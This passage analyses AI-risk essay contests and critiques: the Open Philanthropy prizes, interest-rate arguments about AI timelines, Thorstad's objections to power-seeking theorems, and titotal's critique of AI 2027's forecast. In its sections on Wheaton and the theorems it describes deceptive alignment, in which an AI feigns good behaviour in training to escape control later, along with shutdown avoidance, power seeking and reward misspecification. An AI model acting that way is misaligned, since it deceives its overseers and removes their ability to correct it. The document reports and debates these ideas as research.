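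| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it ruins humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard work on any of these questions, and the same for a standard critique of its position. If nobody won a large prize, it would still pay $50,000 to each of the three most useful entries and $15,000 to at least three more.

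One purpose of the competition was to test a claim, close to titotal's, that experts could easily expose the errors in speculation about AI but can't be bothered to. Beckstead and colleagues hoped that very large prizes would show whether this was true. They also recognised that entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. Good Judgment was therefore to choose a separate jury of superforecasters, who could secure at least $200,000 for an entry that the fund had wrongly passed over.

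One reader pointed out under the Future Fund's announcement that an essay could not win a prize by showing that some other cause deserved the money more, although this would matter just as much to a grantmaker. Another complained that entrants didn't know exactly why Beckstead held his views and might attack arguments he had never accepted, and feared that the fund would then take their failure as evidence that it had been right. Beckstead had explained his reasons at some length, citing reports by Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson, but the complaint was fair. Carlsmith's reviewers could email or call him while they read, whereas the fund would not explain individual decisions to entrants.

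The competition was due to close on 23 December 2022. Before then, FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it was very unlikely anyone would receive a prize. Some sceptics had already responded. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page includes Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk and an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman arguing that AI won't take over the world by outplanning people.

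### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy revived the idea on 10 March 2023 with *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023), which offered $225,000 for six essays, due by 31 May. Schukraft and Favaloro called their prizes "much smaller" than the Future Fund's and hoped that people who had started work for the earlier competition would now publish it. The Future Fund had guaranteed a total of only $195,000, so its large prizes account for nearly all of the difference.

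Each essay had to address one of two questions. The first was how likely it is that someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043. The second was how likely it is that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070.

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees from its teams on global health and the long-run future. The foundation kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their entries to one judge's beliefs, but it published the range of the judges' probabilities, which ran from about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second. After a blind check that each entry was made in good faith, the judges were to choose at least 24 finalists and then the winners. Two-thirds of the score was for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third for clarifying the concepts involved.

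These rules did not include an outside jury like the Future Fund's, so the foundation's own staff decided whether a critic had shown the foundation to be wrong. The main criterion also favoured surprising conclusions. An entrant with better evidence for what the judges already believed could score well only by being clear or by making the judges more confident. The Future Fund had noticed the same bias in its own rules and considered it hard to avoid, because a funder that wants information to change its decisions has to look for changes in its beliefs.

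### Six winners and the direction of their arguments

The contest drew 135 submissions. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) dates the awards to August. Schukraft lists the prize for each winning essay in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

| Winner | Prize | Claim | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years | Later arrival |
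| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn" in AI | Lower risk |
| David Wheaton | $37,500 | AI has a less than 1% chance of faking good behaviour in training by default | Lower risk |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable past events can supply a starting estimate of the risk | Depends on the events chosen |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | Training AI to imitate people probably poses no existential risk | Lower risk from that method |
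| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Forecasts of AI risk should allow for uncertainty about each input | Lower typical risk |

In a "sharp left turn", an AI system suddenly becomes capable in many fields at once, but its good behaviour does not keep up. People who expect one often point to humans, whose abilities grew quickly after a long, slow evolution. If Pope is right that this comparison is no evidence, they need another reason to expect a sharp left turn.

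A made-up example illustrates the effect Bates was interested in. Suppose that catastrophe requires four things to happen, and that each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, but nobody knows which. On average each is 50% likely, so the overall risk averages 6.25%. But in 11 of the 16 possible combinations the risk is below 1%, and a single combination, with a risk of 66%, accounts for most of the average. This uncertainty doesn't reduce the average risk, but it suggests that a funder should try to find out which combination is real, because the best response to a 1% risk is very different from the best response to a 66% risk.

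Most of Cotra's critics argued mainly for earlier AI or greater danger, but none of the winners did. The judges worked for a foundation that already spent heavily on AI risk, so they may have found sceptical arguments more novel. The winning entries therefore show what this panel valued and may not be typical of the other 129.

### What interest rates say about the arrival of AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set aside arguments about how AI works and looked at the price of government bonds. People who expect AI to make them very rich have little reason to save now, because extra money will matter less to them later. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. In both cases fewer people are willing to lend, so borrowers have to pay more. A standard equation in economics, the Ramsey rule, summarises this:

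*r* = ρ + σ*g*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including for the chance that they will be dead), *g* is expected growth, and σ measures how much people want to keep consumption steady over time. With typical values of 1% for ρ and 1 for σ, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%, and the 30% growth in Davidson's definition of explosive growth implies 31%. At the end of 2022, the US government could borrow for 30 years at 1.6% after inflation.

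Because the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain, the three economists used probability forecasts of that date in a version of this model. They assumed that the AI, once it arrived, would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30%.

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
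| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043, close to Cotra's 2022 forecast | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

In this model, the interest rate depends little on whether the AI is safe. With Cotra's dates, the rate is 5.8% if extinction is impossible and 6.3% if extinction is certain.

The argument is much better at ruling out very early dates than moderate ones. With no chance of transformative AI, the model predicts an interest rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 points above the actual rate. Chow and colleagues blame the model's simplicity and say readers should look at the predicted rise instead of the level. But nobody can observe what the interest rate would be in a world without AI, and a 20% chance of AI by 2043 changes the prediction by less than the model's existing error. A judge who put that chance at 45% therefore had to explain why the actual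 rate was so low, but one who put it at 10% did not.

The economists also allowed that markets might be wrong. Anyone who thought so could bet on rising interest rates, and the economists estimated that about $1 trillion was at stake in American government bonds alone. A philanthropist who expected AI soon could also borrow cheaply and spend the money on safety research now.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that an informed investor has no reason to make the bet. It compared the bet to a machine that pays its owner $100 the day after transformative AI arrives, when the owner is either dead or so rich that $100 is worthless. Nobody should want to own the machine at the end, so the only reason to buy it earlier is the hope of selling it to someone more foolish. The economists had answered that interest rates could rise well before AI arrives, in time for the investor to enjoy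 the profit. The reply countered that this would be a bet on when ordinary savers change their habits, because it would take something like tens of millions of people, not a few well-informed ones, spending more to affect interest rates.

A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, made the related point that no financial analyst earns a living by working out whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%. These replies weaken the inference that the best-informed investors expect an ordinary future, though they don't refute the claim that most savers do.

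Later work questioned whether good news for AI raises interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker's objection that growth also brings new and better goods. People might save more if a dollar will buy something far more desirable in twenty years. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who models people with different circumstances instead of one average saver. In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero.

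Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bond markets moved around the releases of major AI models. Their updated study covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Interest rates on long-term American government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The other 13 had no statistically significant effect.

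The simple model predicts that interest rates rise when AI seems closer, provided investors expect it to bring rapid growth or extinction. Andrews and Farboodi offer several explanations for the fall in rates. Investors may have lowered their expectations of growth or of an extreme outcome, or the gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save a lot. The data can't show which is right. The result suggests that investors take AI seriously, and it makes a low interest rate much weaker evidence that they expect AI to be far away.

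### Why Wheaton thought deceptive alignment unlikely

Wheaton's essay is about deceptive alignment during training. A deceptively aligned AI system has a goal its designers didn't intend, understands that they are training it, and behaves well so that it can pursue its own goal after escaping their control. Carlsmith's third premise depends partly on how likely such systems are, because they would pass ordinary tests.

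Wheaton argued that a system needs four properties to be deceptive: it pursues goals, its goals reach beyond the current round of training, it understands what its designers want, and it knows it is in training. He thought the outcome depended on the order in which these properties appear.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This teaches it a lot about instructions and ethics, so it can understand what people want before it has any strong goals. Training doesn't reward it for making a worse prediction now to improve a later one, so it doesn't encourage the model to develop long-term goals. Knowing that it is in training also wouldn't help the model predict ordinary text.

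Wheaton added that training changes a model in tiny steps, each of which has to improve performance immediately. Slightly longer-term goals and the knowledge that it is in training each help a model deceive only if it already has the other, so neither should develop for the sake of the other.

In the next stage, developers reward the model for following instructions within ethical limits. Because the model already has these concepts, training can base its goals on them directly. The model may misunderstand what people want, but it can't be deceiving them if it knows of no difference between their goal and its own. Further training should correct the mistake. The dangerous case is a model that settles on an unrelated long-term goal before it learns what its developers want. Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment below 1%.

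Wheaton's conclusion assumes that developers keep using roughly this kind of training, starting with short tasks before moving to longer ones. It also excludes systems that manipulate people simply because manipulation earns a high reward, which he thought more plausible. So a reader could accept his whole argument and still think AI very dangerous.

One commenter on LessWrong objected to Wheaton's definition of a system's awareness of its situation. The definition seemed to require the system not only to know that it was in training but also to care about how training would affect its later goals. Wheaton treats awareness and long-term goals as separate properties, neither of which can begin to develop without the other. If the definition of one already includes part of the other, that result partly follows from the definition.

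Other researchers dispute that training would correct the fault. A deceptive system and an honest one behave identically while developers are watching, so rewarding good behaviour can't distinguish them. The outcome then depends on which kind of system training produces more easily, and some researchers think it favours deception. *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* presents a sceptic who puts the probability of deceptive alignment at 0.1% to 1% and an advocate who puts it at 40%. The advocate begins with job seekers and politicians, who often hide their motives when other people are selecting among them. The comparison is a reason to investigate deception, but job seekers already have long-term goals, and Wheaton asks how a model would acquire them.

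In a 2023 report on the same subject, published a few months after the contest, Carlsmith put the chance at roughly 25% for goal-directed AI sophisticated enough to deceive, if developers train it with standard methods. His estimate was at least 25 times the figure in an essay for which the foundation had just paid $37,500, though one analyst's estimate doesn't represent the foundation's view.

### Who bears the cost of a losing essay

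The prize money came to about $1,670 for each of the 135 submissions, less than a sixth of what Good Judgment's contract cost per reviewer.

The average prize was $37,500, and an entrant picked at random had a 4.4% chance of winning one. For comparison, a researcher would earn $100,000 in a 2,000-hour year at the $50 an hour assumed in the table.

| Time spent on the essay | Value of that time | Chance of an average prize needed to break even |
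|---|---|---|
| 33 hours | $1,670 | 4.4% |
| 1 month | $8,300 | 22% |
| 3 months | $25,000 | 67% |
| 6 months | $50,000 | over 100% |
| 14 months, as Cotra spent | $117,000 | over 100% |

On these assumptions, the average entrant would have lost money by spending a week or more on an entry. Thorstad thinks a good critique requires six months, and someone who spent that long would have needed to be certain of a first prize to break even.

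Cotra would have received her salary even if nobody had found her report convincing, whereas a losing entrant earns nothing. Skill reduces this risk but can't remove it. Schukraft could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners. The funder takes much less risk because it reads 135 entries and pays for only six. If each entrant spent only 40 hours, together they would have contributed about $270,000 worth of work for $225,000 in prizes. The Future Fund's collapse added the risk that the money might vanish before anyone won it. These risks gave titotal reason to prefer a steady salary to prizes.

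An essay can still be worth writing for other reasons, such as reputation or a later publication. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted theirs in January 2023, two months before the contest opened. They may have had a prize in mind, because Open Philanthropy had already announced that a contest was coming and their calculations use the Future Fund's thresholds as benchmarks. They wrote that they could have spent another 1,000 hours on the data and the model, but that this was a blog post, not a journal article.

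*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) extended an argument that had won Open Philanthropy's top prize. It added survey data on inflation expectations from 89 countries and a more careful test of whether expected growth raises interest rates. The paper acknowledges financial support from the Institute for Humane Studies and a fund at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

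### Five thousand words against two hundred pages

The contest had no length limit, but Open Philanthropy warned that it expected to find pieces over 5,000 words, not counting notes and references, harder to engage with. The judges had a practical reason, since all 135 essays at that length would have totaled 675,000 words. But Carlsmith's brain report alone has roughly 75,000 words, about fifteen times the suggested length for a reply.

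Five thousand words are enough to dispute one input, such as Cotra's estimate of progress in algorithms, or to make an argument that avoids the reports' reasoning altogether, as the essay on interest rates does. They are too few to go through the premises, data and model of a 200-page report one by one. The foundation asked critics to be brief, although it had published its own case at whatever length it needed.

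Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which is more than a hundred pages long and didn't win a prize. It mainly argues that transformative AGI by 2043 requires ten conditions to hold, including suitable algorithms, cheap enough computation, capable robots and no derailment by war, and it multiplies their probabilities to get about 0.4%.

Soares's objection to Carlsmith's six premises also applies to this method, and ten steps make the problem worse. Ten conditions with a probability of 58% each also multiply to about 0.4%, so a forecaster can think every step more likely than not and still conclude that the result is nearly impossible. Success in the earlier steps should also raise the later probabilities, since there would be an enormous incentive to build more chips once the algorithms had been invented and were cheap to run.

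The paper also uses financial markets as evidence, less carefully than the winning essay did. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described a one-year interest rate of 1.2% after inflation as "utterly at odds" with AGI arriving within 20 years. But a one-year rate covers only the first of those years, so it is almost no evidence about the rest. They also cited the 30-year rate, which was 1.6% in May 2023. That is better evidence, though the replies to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply to it as well. They also expected approaching AGI to make asset prices vary more, and to widen the gap between assets that AGI would help and those it would replace. Prices looked normal to them, but they admitted that these are hard to interpret.

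Length alone may not explain why the paper lost, since the winning essay on interest rates is also more than 5,000 words long. But its authors told readers that two sections, totaling 700 words, contained the main argument. A judge could test that argument in minutes, whereas the case for 0.4% depends on ten estimates, each in a different subject.

### What the judges said about their own beliefs

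The foundation had published the range of the judges' beliefs before the contest and could have done so again afterwards. When Schukraft announced the winners, he gave no new figures and didn't say that any judge had changed an estimate.

Schukraft added that the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays and found some of the arguments much more convincing than others. He said the judges liked some essays for arguing clearly, even though they rejected the conclusions. The rules also rewarded clarity, so a prize is not evidence that an essay changed a judge's mind. Schukraft didn't say which arguments the judges had found convincing, so a reader can't tell whether the interest-rate essay made anyone expect AI later.

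Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the persuasion tournament, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The award was larger than any individual essayist's prize. The foundation had not paid for the tournament itself, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million in grants over three years for the institute's later research.

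## Critics who wrote without the funder's pay

David Thorstad, who gave the lowest risk estimate of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, has continued to criticise the argument in academic papers, on a university salary. In 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, used his spare time to write a detailed critique of a widely read forecast of superhuman AI. Both chose their own targets and length, without a funder's questionnaire or a suggested limit of 5,000 words.

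### Thorstad's ties to the Global Priorities Institute

Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that he first worked on longtermism mostly because it was his job. The research came with a postdoctoral post he took at Oxford in 2020 with Hilary Greaves, a former director of the Global Priorities Institute. He stayed with the subject because he thought the idea was influential and wanted people to get it right.

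Open Philanthropy was one of the institute's main funders, so its money helped bring Thorstad, one of the foundation's most persistent critics, into the field. His connection with the institute continued after he moved to Vanderbilt University. Thorstad (2024) attacked the mathematical side of the case for AI risk in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, which the institute published in its working paper series. He also edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, in which Carlsmith published a shorter version of his report in 2025.

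Thorstad is therefore less of an outsider than the source of his salary suggests. The ties do not appear to have softened his criticism, since he argues that philanthropists should move money from AI risk to urgent present-day problems. They may have helped him start the work. If titotal is right about motives, doubters have little reason to spend years on a danger they consider remote, but a paid post gave Thorstad a reason to begin.

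### Useful power and pursued power

Carlsmith expects capable AI systems with flawed goals to seek power by default, because power helps with almost any goal. In a solo paper from June 2026, Thorstad separates three claims that he thinks people conflate.

| Thorstad's name for the claim | What it means for power |
|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Having power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals |
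| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek power |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would probably seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control |

In an influential 2012 definition, Nick Bostrom moves from the first claim to the second with the word "implying". Thorstad thinks this step needs its own argument, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim is stronger still. Most people want some money and influence, fewer would badly hurt others to get more, and hardly anyone wants permanent control of humanity.

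A common reply is that an AI system might lack those other values because its designers failed to give it the right goals. Thorstad answers that a small fault wouldn't make a system dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned on most definitions but wouldn't threaten anyone. To be dangerous, a system would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that gains in that area outweighed the harm.

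Some real systems have learned the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one program for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another program, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple programs, whereas modern language models have learned a great deal about what people want. He asked GPT-4o, which he called far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons.

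That conversation is weak evidence, because a model's answers about what it would do may differ from its actions when it works towards a goal over many steps. Carlsmith also worries about systems that understand human morality well and use that understanding to hide their aims, and Thorstad lists deception among the reasons people may fail to detect bad goals. Thorstad's test does count against the older picture of a machine that causes disaster by taking an instruction too literally.

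### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. The best-known attempt is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The power it has in state *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward that the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. γ is the weight on future rewards, between 0 and 1, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well the agent can do later, averaged over those reward functions.

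Turner and colleagues then prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, a state with more options gives an agent at least as much power as one with fewer, and that keeping options open is usually the best move. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to shutdown and the two places, and in four of them the 3 falls inside the room, so the agent should avoid shutdown. If the room had 99 places and all the rewards were different, shutdown would be best in only one case in 100.

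Thorstad accepts the mathematics but makes three objections to the conclusion people draw from it. The first is that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is much less than taking control of humanity. An agent devoted to helping people would also want to be in a good position to achieve its goal. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the best strategies will involve accumulating resources at other agents' expense. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, has argued that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

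For the second objection, Thorstad invents "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states with different rewards and replaces shutdown in the example above, the highest reward falls inside it in 1,000 cases out of 1,002. By the same reasoning as before, almost every agent should enter Dreamland. If that is right, there is an easy way to make AI safe. Someone could reply that a clever agent would treat all that sheep-counting as one dull option, but they would then have to give up counting states, which was the reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

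Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. He would help an old woman across the street, but he could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values he places on those four acts would make him a criminal. Nobody concludes that he is harmless by luck, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random. The theorems don't address whether AI training is more like an upbringing or a random draw.

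The 2024 version also covers an older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, whose own estimate of the risk was the highest among Carlsmith's reviewers. In their model, the universe has several regions, and an agent strips resources from regions it cares little about to improve the ones it values more. Thorstad replies that designers could give the human region a high weight, so that the agent would bring resources to people. This does not answer Soares, who thinks nobody knows how to give a very capable system the values its designers choose.

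### What defenders can answer

Turner and his co-authors appear not to have published a reply to these objections. Turner had tried to connect the mathematics to real training in a 2022 paper with Prasad Tadepalli, which Thorstad quotes. They suggested that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an AI system, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most settings would produce systems that seek power. Turner and Tadepalli called this speculation, and the argument is also incomplete, because developers don't choose their settings at random.

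Carlsmith has a better defence, because his argument doesn't depend on the theorems and may not need Thorstad's third claim, which is about what a wide range of intelligent agents would probably do. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power on a large scale. If developers released thousands of systems and one in a hundred had extreme ambitions, that premise could be true even though Thorstad's third claim would be false. People could also lose control to many systems that each seek only a moderate amount of power, as in Carlsmith's example of rival programs competing for clicks.

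But if only a few unusual systems are dangerous, as this defence allows, we can learn little about how many there will be from the general observation that power is useful. Carlsmith would need evidence about how training produces them. Thorstad has shown that the theorems don't provide that evidence, but not that such systems are very unlikely, as his own estimate of 0.00002% requires. He explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that he keeps such estimates out of his academic papers because referees would object, rightly in his view, that his arguments don't support a particular number.

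### An editor who thought the targets too weak

Thorstad wrote on the same forum that leading journals usually reject his criticisms of effective altruism because a referee or editor thinks the views he criticises are too poor to deserve comment. When the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on the theorems, the editor described the arguments as a mixture of "silly napkin-math", speculative metaphysics and formal studies of learning agents, and thought most of it was "computer scientists verging into bad philosophy of mind and futurism". The editor thought the people who made these arguments wanted to pretend they were doing science, and that a published takedown might help them do so.

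Thorstad says that almost all his academic readers have less confidence in many of these claims than he does. One referee complained that another of his papers was too mild, so he strengthened a sentence that had called the value of reducing existential risk "far from astronomical" under many assumptions.

The rejection letter describes how philosophers leave arguments they think are bad unanswered, which pay would not change. Supporters of such an argument may see no reply in the journals and conclude that philosophers have none. The editor's dismissal was also too sweeping. Turner and colleagues had published their theorems in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so expert reviewers had judged them worth printing. Thorstad accepts the theorems but objects that people draw too much from them, which is a reason to publish a rebuttal.

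Thorstad's own standards also limit what he will answer. He told Into AI Safety that people often asked him to respond to forum posts, blog posts and online chats, which he thought fell below the standard for a serious academic reply. When he decided around 2021 to write about AI risk, he chose the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. It was already losing popularity, but two eminent philosophers, Bostrom and David Chalmers, had defended it. The journal *Philosophical Studies* printed his article in 2025. By then some supporters were telling him that they had only meant something weaker, while others had built new models to defend the idea. A critic who waits for academic versions of an argument, and then for peer review, may answer a case that its supporters have already changed.

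### AI 2027 and the model behind it

Thorstad also told Into AI Safety that *AI 2027* disheartened him because its authors were serious people who could have done better. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario in April 2025. The group is a non-profit that depends on donations, and it is unclear how much, if any, came from Open Philanthropy. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland had both reviewed Carlsmith's report.

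*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story, written up by Scott Alexander, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the economy within a year or two. Whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. Five research supplements and a set of computer simulations accompany the story. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, says he was at first content to wait for the predictions to fail. He changed his mind as the story kept spreading and a video about it drew millions of views. His critique came out on 19 June, about eleven weeks after the scenario. It is almost as long as the supplement it criticises and has about a dozen original graphs, but it covers only that one supplement, the forecast of when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman coder". This means an AI that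 can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

The simpler of the forecast's two methods uses METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Lifland and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumed it doubled every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of one and a half months of human work, and Lifland thought ten years. They gave a 40% to 45% probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

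### A curve that reaches infinity in under four years

On this curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for *n* doublings is

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so AI then has an infinite time horizon. titotal noticed that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. The table uses the formula to find when AI reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours and leaves out any help AI gives to AI research.

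| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

The second row describes an AI that is, by this measure, 60 billion times less capable than the systems of early 2025. It would need another 13 years to catch up with steady doubling, but only about eight months on the accelerating curve.

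A Reddit user had already tried the same change to the starting point in the forecast's simulation. The most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the simulation also gave weight to slower curves. The starting point therefore did matter to the overall forecast.

The 10% figure matters far more. The time to infinity is 4.5 months divided by the rate of shrinkage, so it is seven and a half years at a rate of 5% and less than two years at 20%. The original model included no uncertainty in this rate, although it drew many less important inputs from wide distributions.

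Davidson had defended Roodman's growth model by arguing that a formula can be accurate for a few years even if it eventually breaks down, and titotal concedes the point here. He then asks why one should choose this curve, and finds four arguments in the supplement.

One of the arguments supports the opposite conclusion. The authors noted that companies used to hold finished models for months before releasing them and now release them sooner. But if an old model was ready seven months before its release and a new one only one month before, they were finished six months further apart than they were released, so progress was slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

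Two other arguments are suggestive at best. METR had measured faster doubling in 2024 and 2025, but from few data points, and many curves would fit a recent speed-up. The authors also thought that going from week-long to year-long tasks requires fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal doubts this because the internet has far more worked examples of short tasks for a language model to learn from.

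The last argument is that an AI better than people at everything should have an infinite time horizon. The authors were unsure about it, and titotal rejects it. A commenter under *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* defended it well, arguing that if a person gets a thousand years for a task, the AI gets a comparable amount of time, so an AI that can match people should match them at any length. This is a reason to expect very long horizons eventually, but it isn't evidence of how soon they will come, or a reason for each doubling to take 10% less time than the last.

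### How well the model fitted the past

The forecast also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, and it applies this speedup even to the "exponential" curve, so that curve accelerates too. When titotal ran the equation backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by 3% to 30%. With this assumed speedup included, the median accelerating curve no longer matches METR's past measurements. A commenter proposed an easy fix, adding a fixed human contribution to a growing AI contribution so that only the AI contribution shrinks when the model runs backwards.

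Even a model that fit the past would not settle the date, because METR's data had only 11 points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, and saw almost no difference in how well they matched. By 2030, one curve gives an infinite horizon and the other gives a few months. He then drew six possible futures, none of which he endorses, to show how much the choice of story matters.

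| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024 and 2025 continues steadily | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run rate continues | 2031 | 2035 |
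| Progress levels off | never | never |

The authors preferred their second method, which first asks when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Their write-up fits a curve to past scores, but titotal found that the simulation doesn't use the result and instead uses dates that Lifland and Jurkovic entered themselves. titotal first called the write-up false on this point because he thought it left those dates out. He later found them in one of its tables and apologised, though he still considered the presentation misleading.

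He also found that a graph Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared from the *AI 2027* website as new AI models came out was not produced by the forecasting model. On the graph, each doubling took 15% less time than the one before, instead of 10%. The graph also left out the two oldest data points and showed the newest at twice its true value.

A reader found another oddity in the forecast's weights. If 45% of the probability is on a curve that nearly always gives early dates, reaching the overall median takes only five more percentage points, and these come from the fastest ninth of the runs on the exponential curve. Widening the uncertainty about that curve makes its fastest runs even faster, so on this simplified account, more uncertainty would make the forecast earlier.

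### A $500 bounty and a partial concession

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He replied at length for himself and Kokotajlo in the comments under *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and awarded titotal $500 under the project's reward scheme for finding mistakes. They admitted that the graph didn't represent the model. Lifland said he had meant to replace it before the deadline but ran out of time. They also promised to state more clearly that the "exponential" case accelerates and that the RE-Bench dates include personal judgement, and said they might drop RE-Bench from the model.

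They rejected the main conclusion. They argued that some factors obviously matter even though nobody has data on them, and that leaving those factors out would be worse than estimating them. They called their model the least bad one available and challenged others to do better. They were clearly right on one detail. titotal had shown that an unconstrained fit to the RE-Bench scores gives a ceiling of about 0.5, but the test's reference solutions already score 1.0, so that fit can't be correct. titotal hadn't believed the fit either, and had used it to show that the data alone can't determine the ceiling.

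Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly change his median date, but later edited the comment to say that changes made in response to the critique plausibly would. He admitted that he had probably tuned the model somewhat to his existing beliefs without meaning to, and agreed that its many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust it.

It is hard to say how much titotal changed the forecast, because Lifland had already put a revised model online by 8 June, before the critique came out. The revised model gave the 10% figure a range. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, roughly two years later than before, but it still gave a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027. It also raised to about 90% the chance that growth would eventually become superexponential, often after a delay. Lifland's reason was that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks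 feels much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks.

titotal answered that on the original curve AI would go from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. That is hardly enough time to train a new model, let alone to gather new data or build new data centres. He suspected that the authors were counting the same acceleration twice, once in the curve and once in the separate allowance for AI research.

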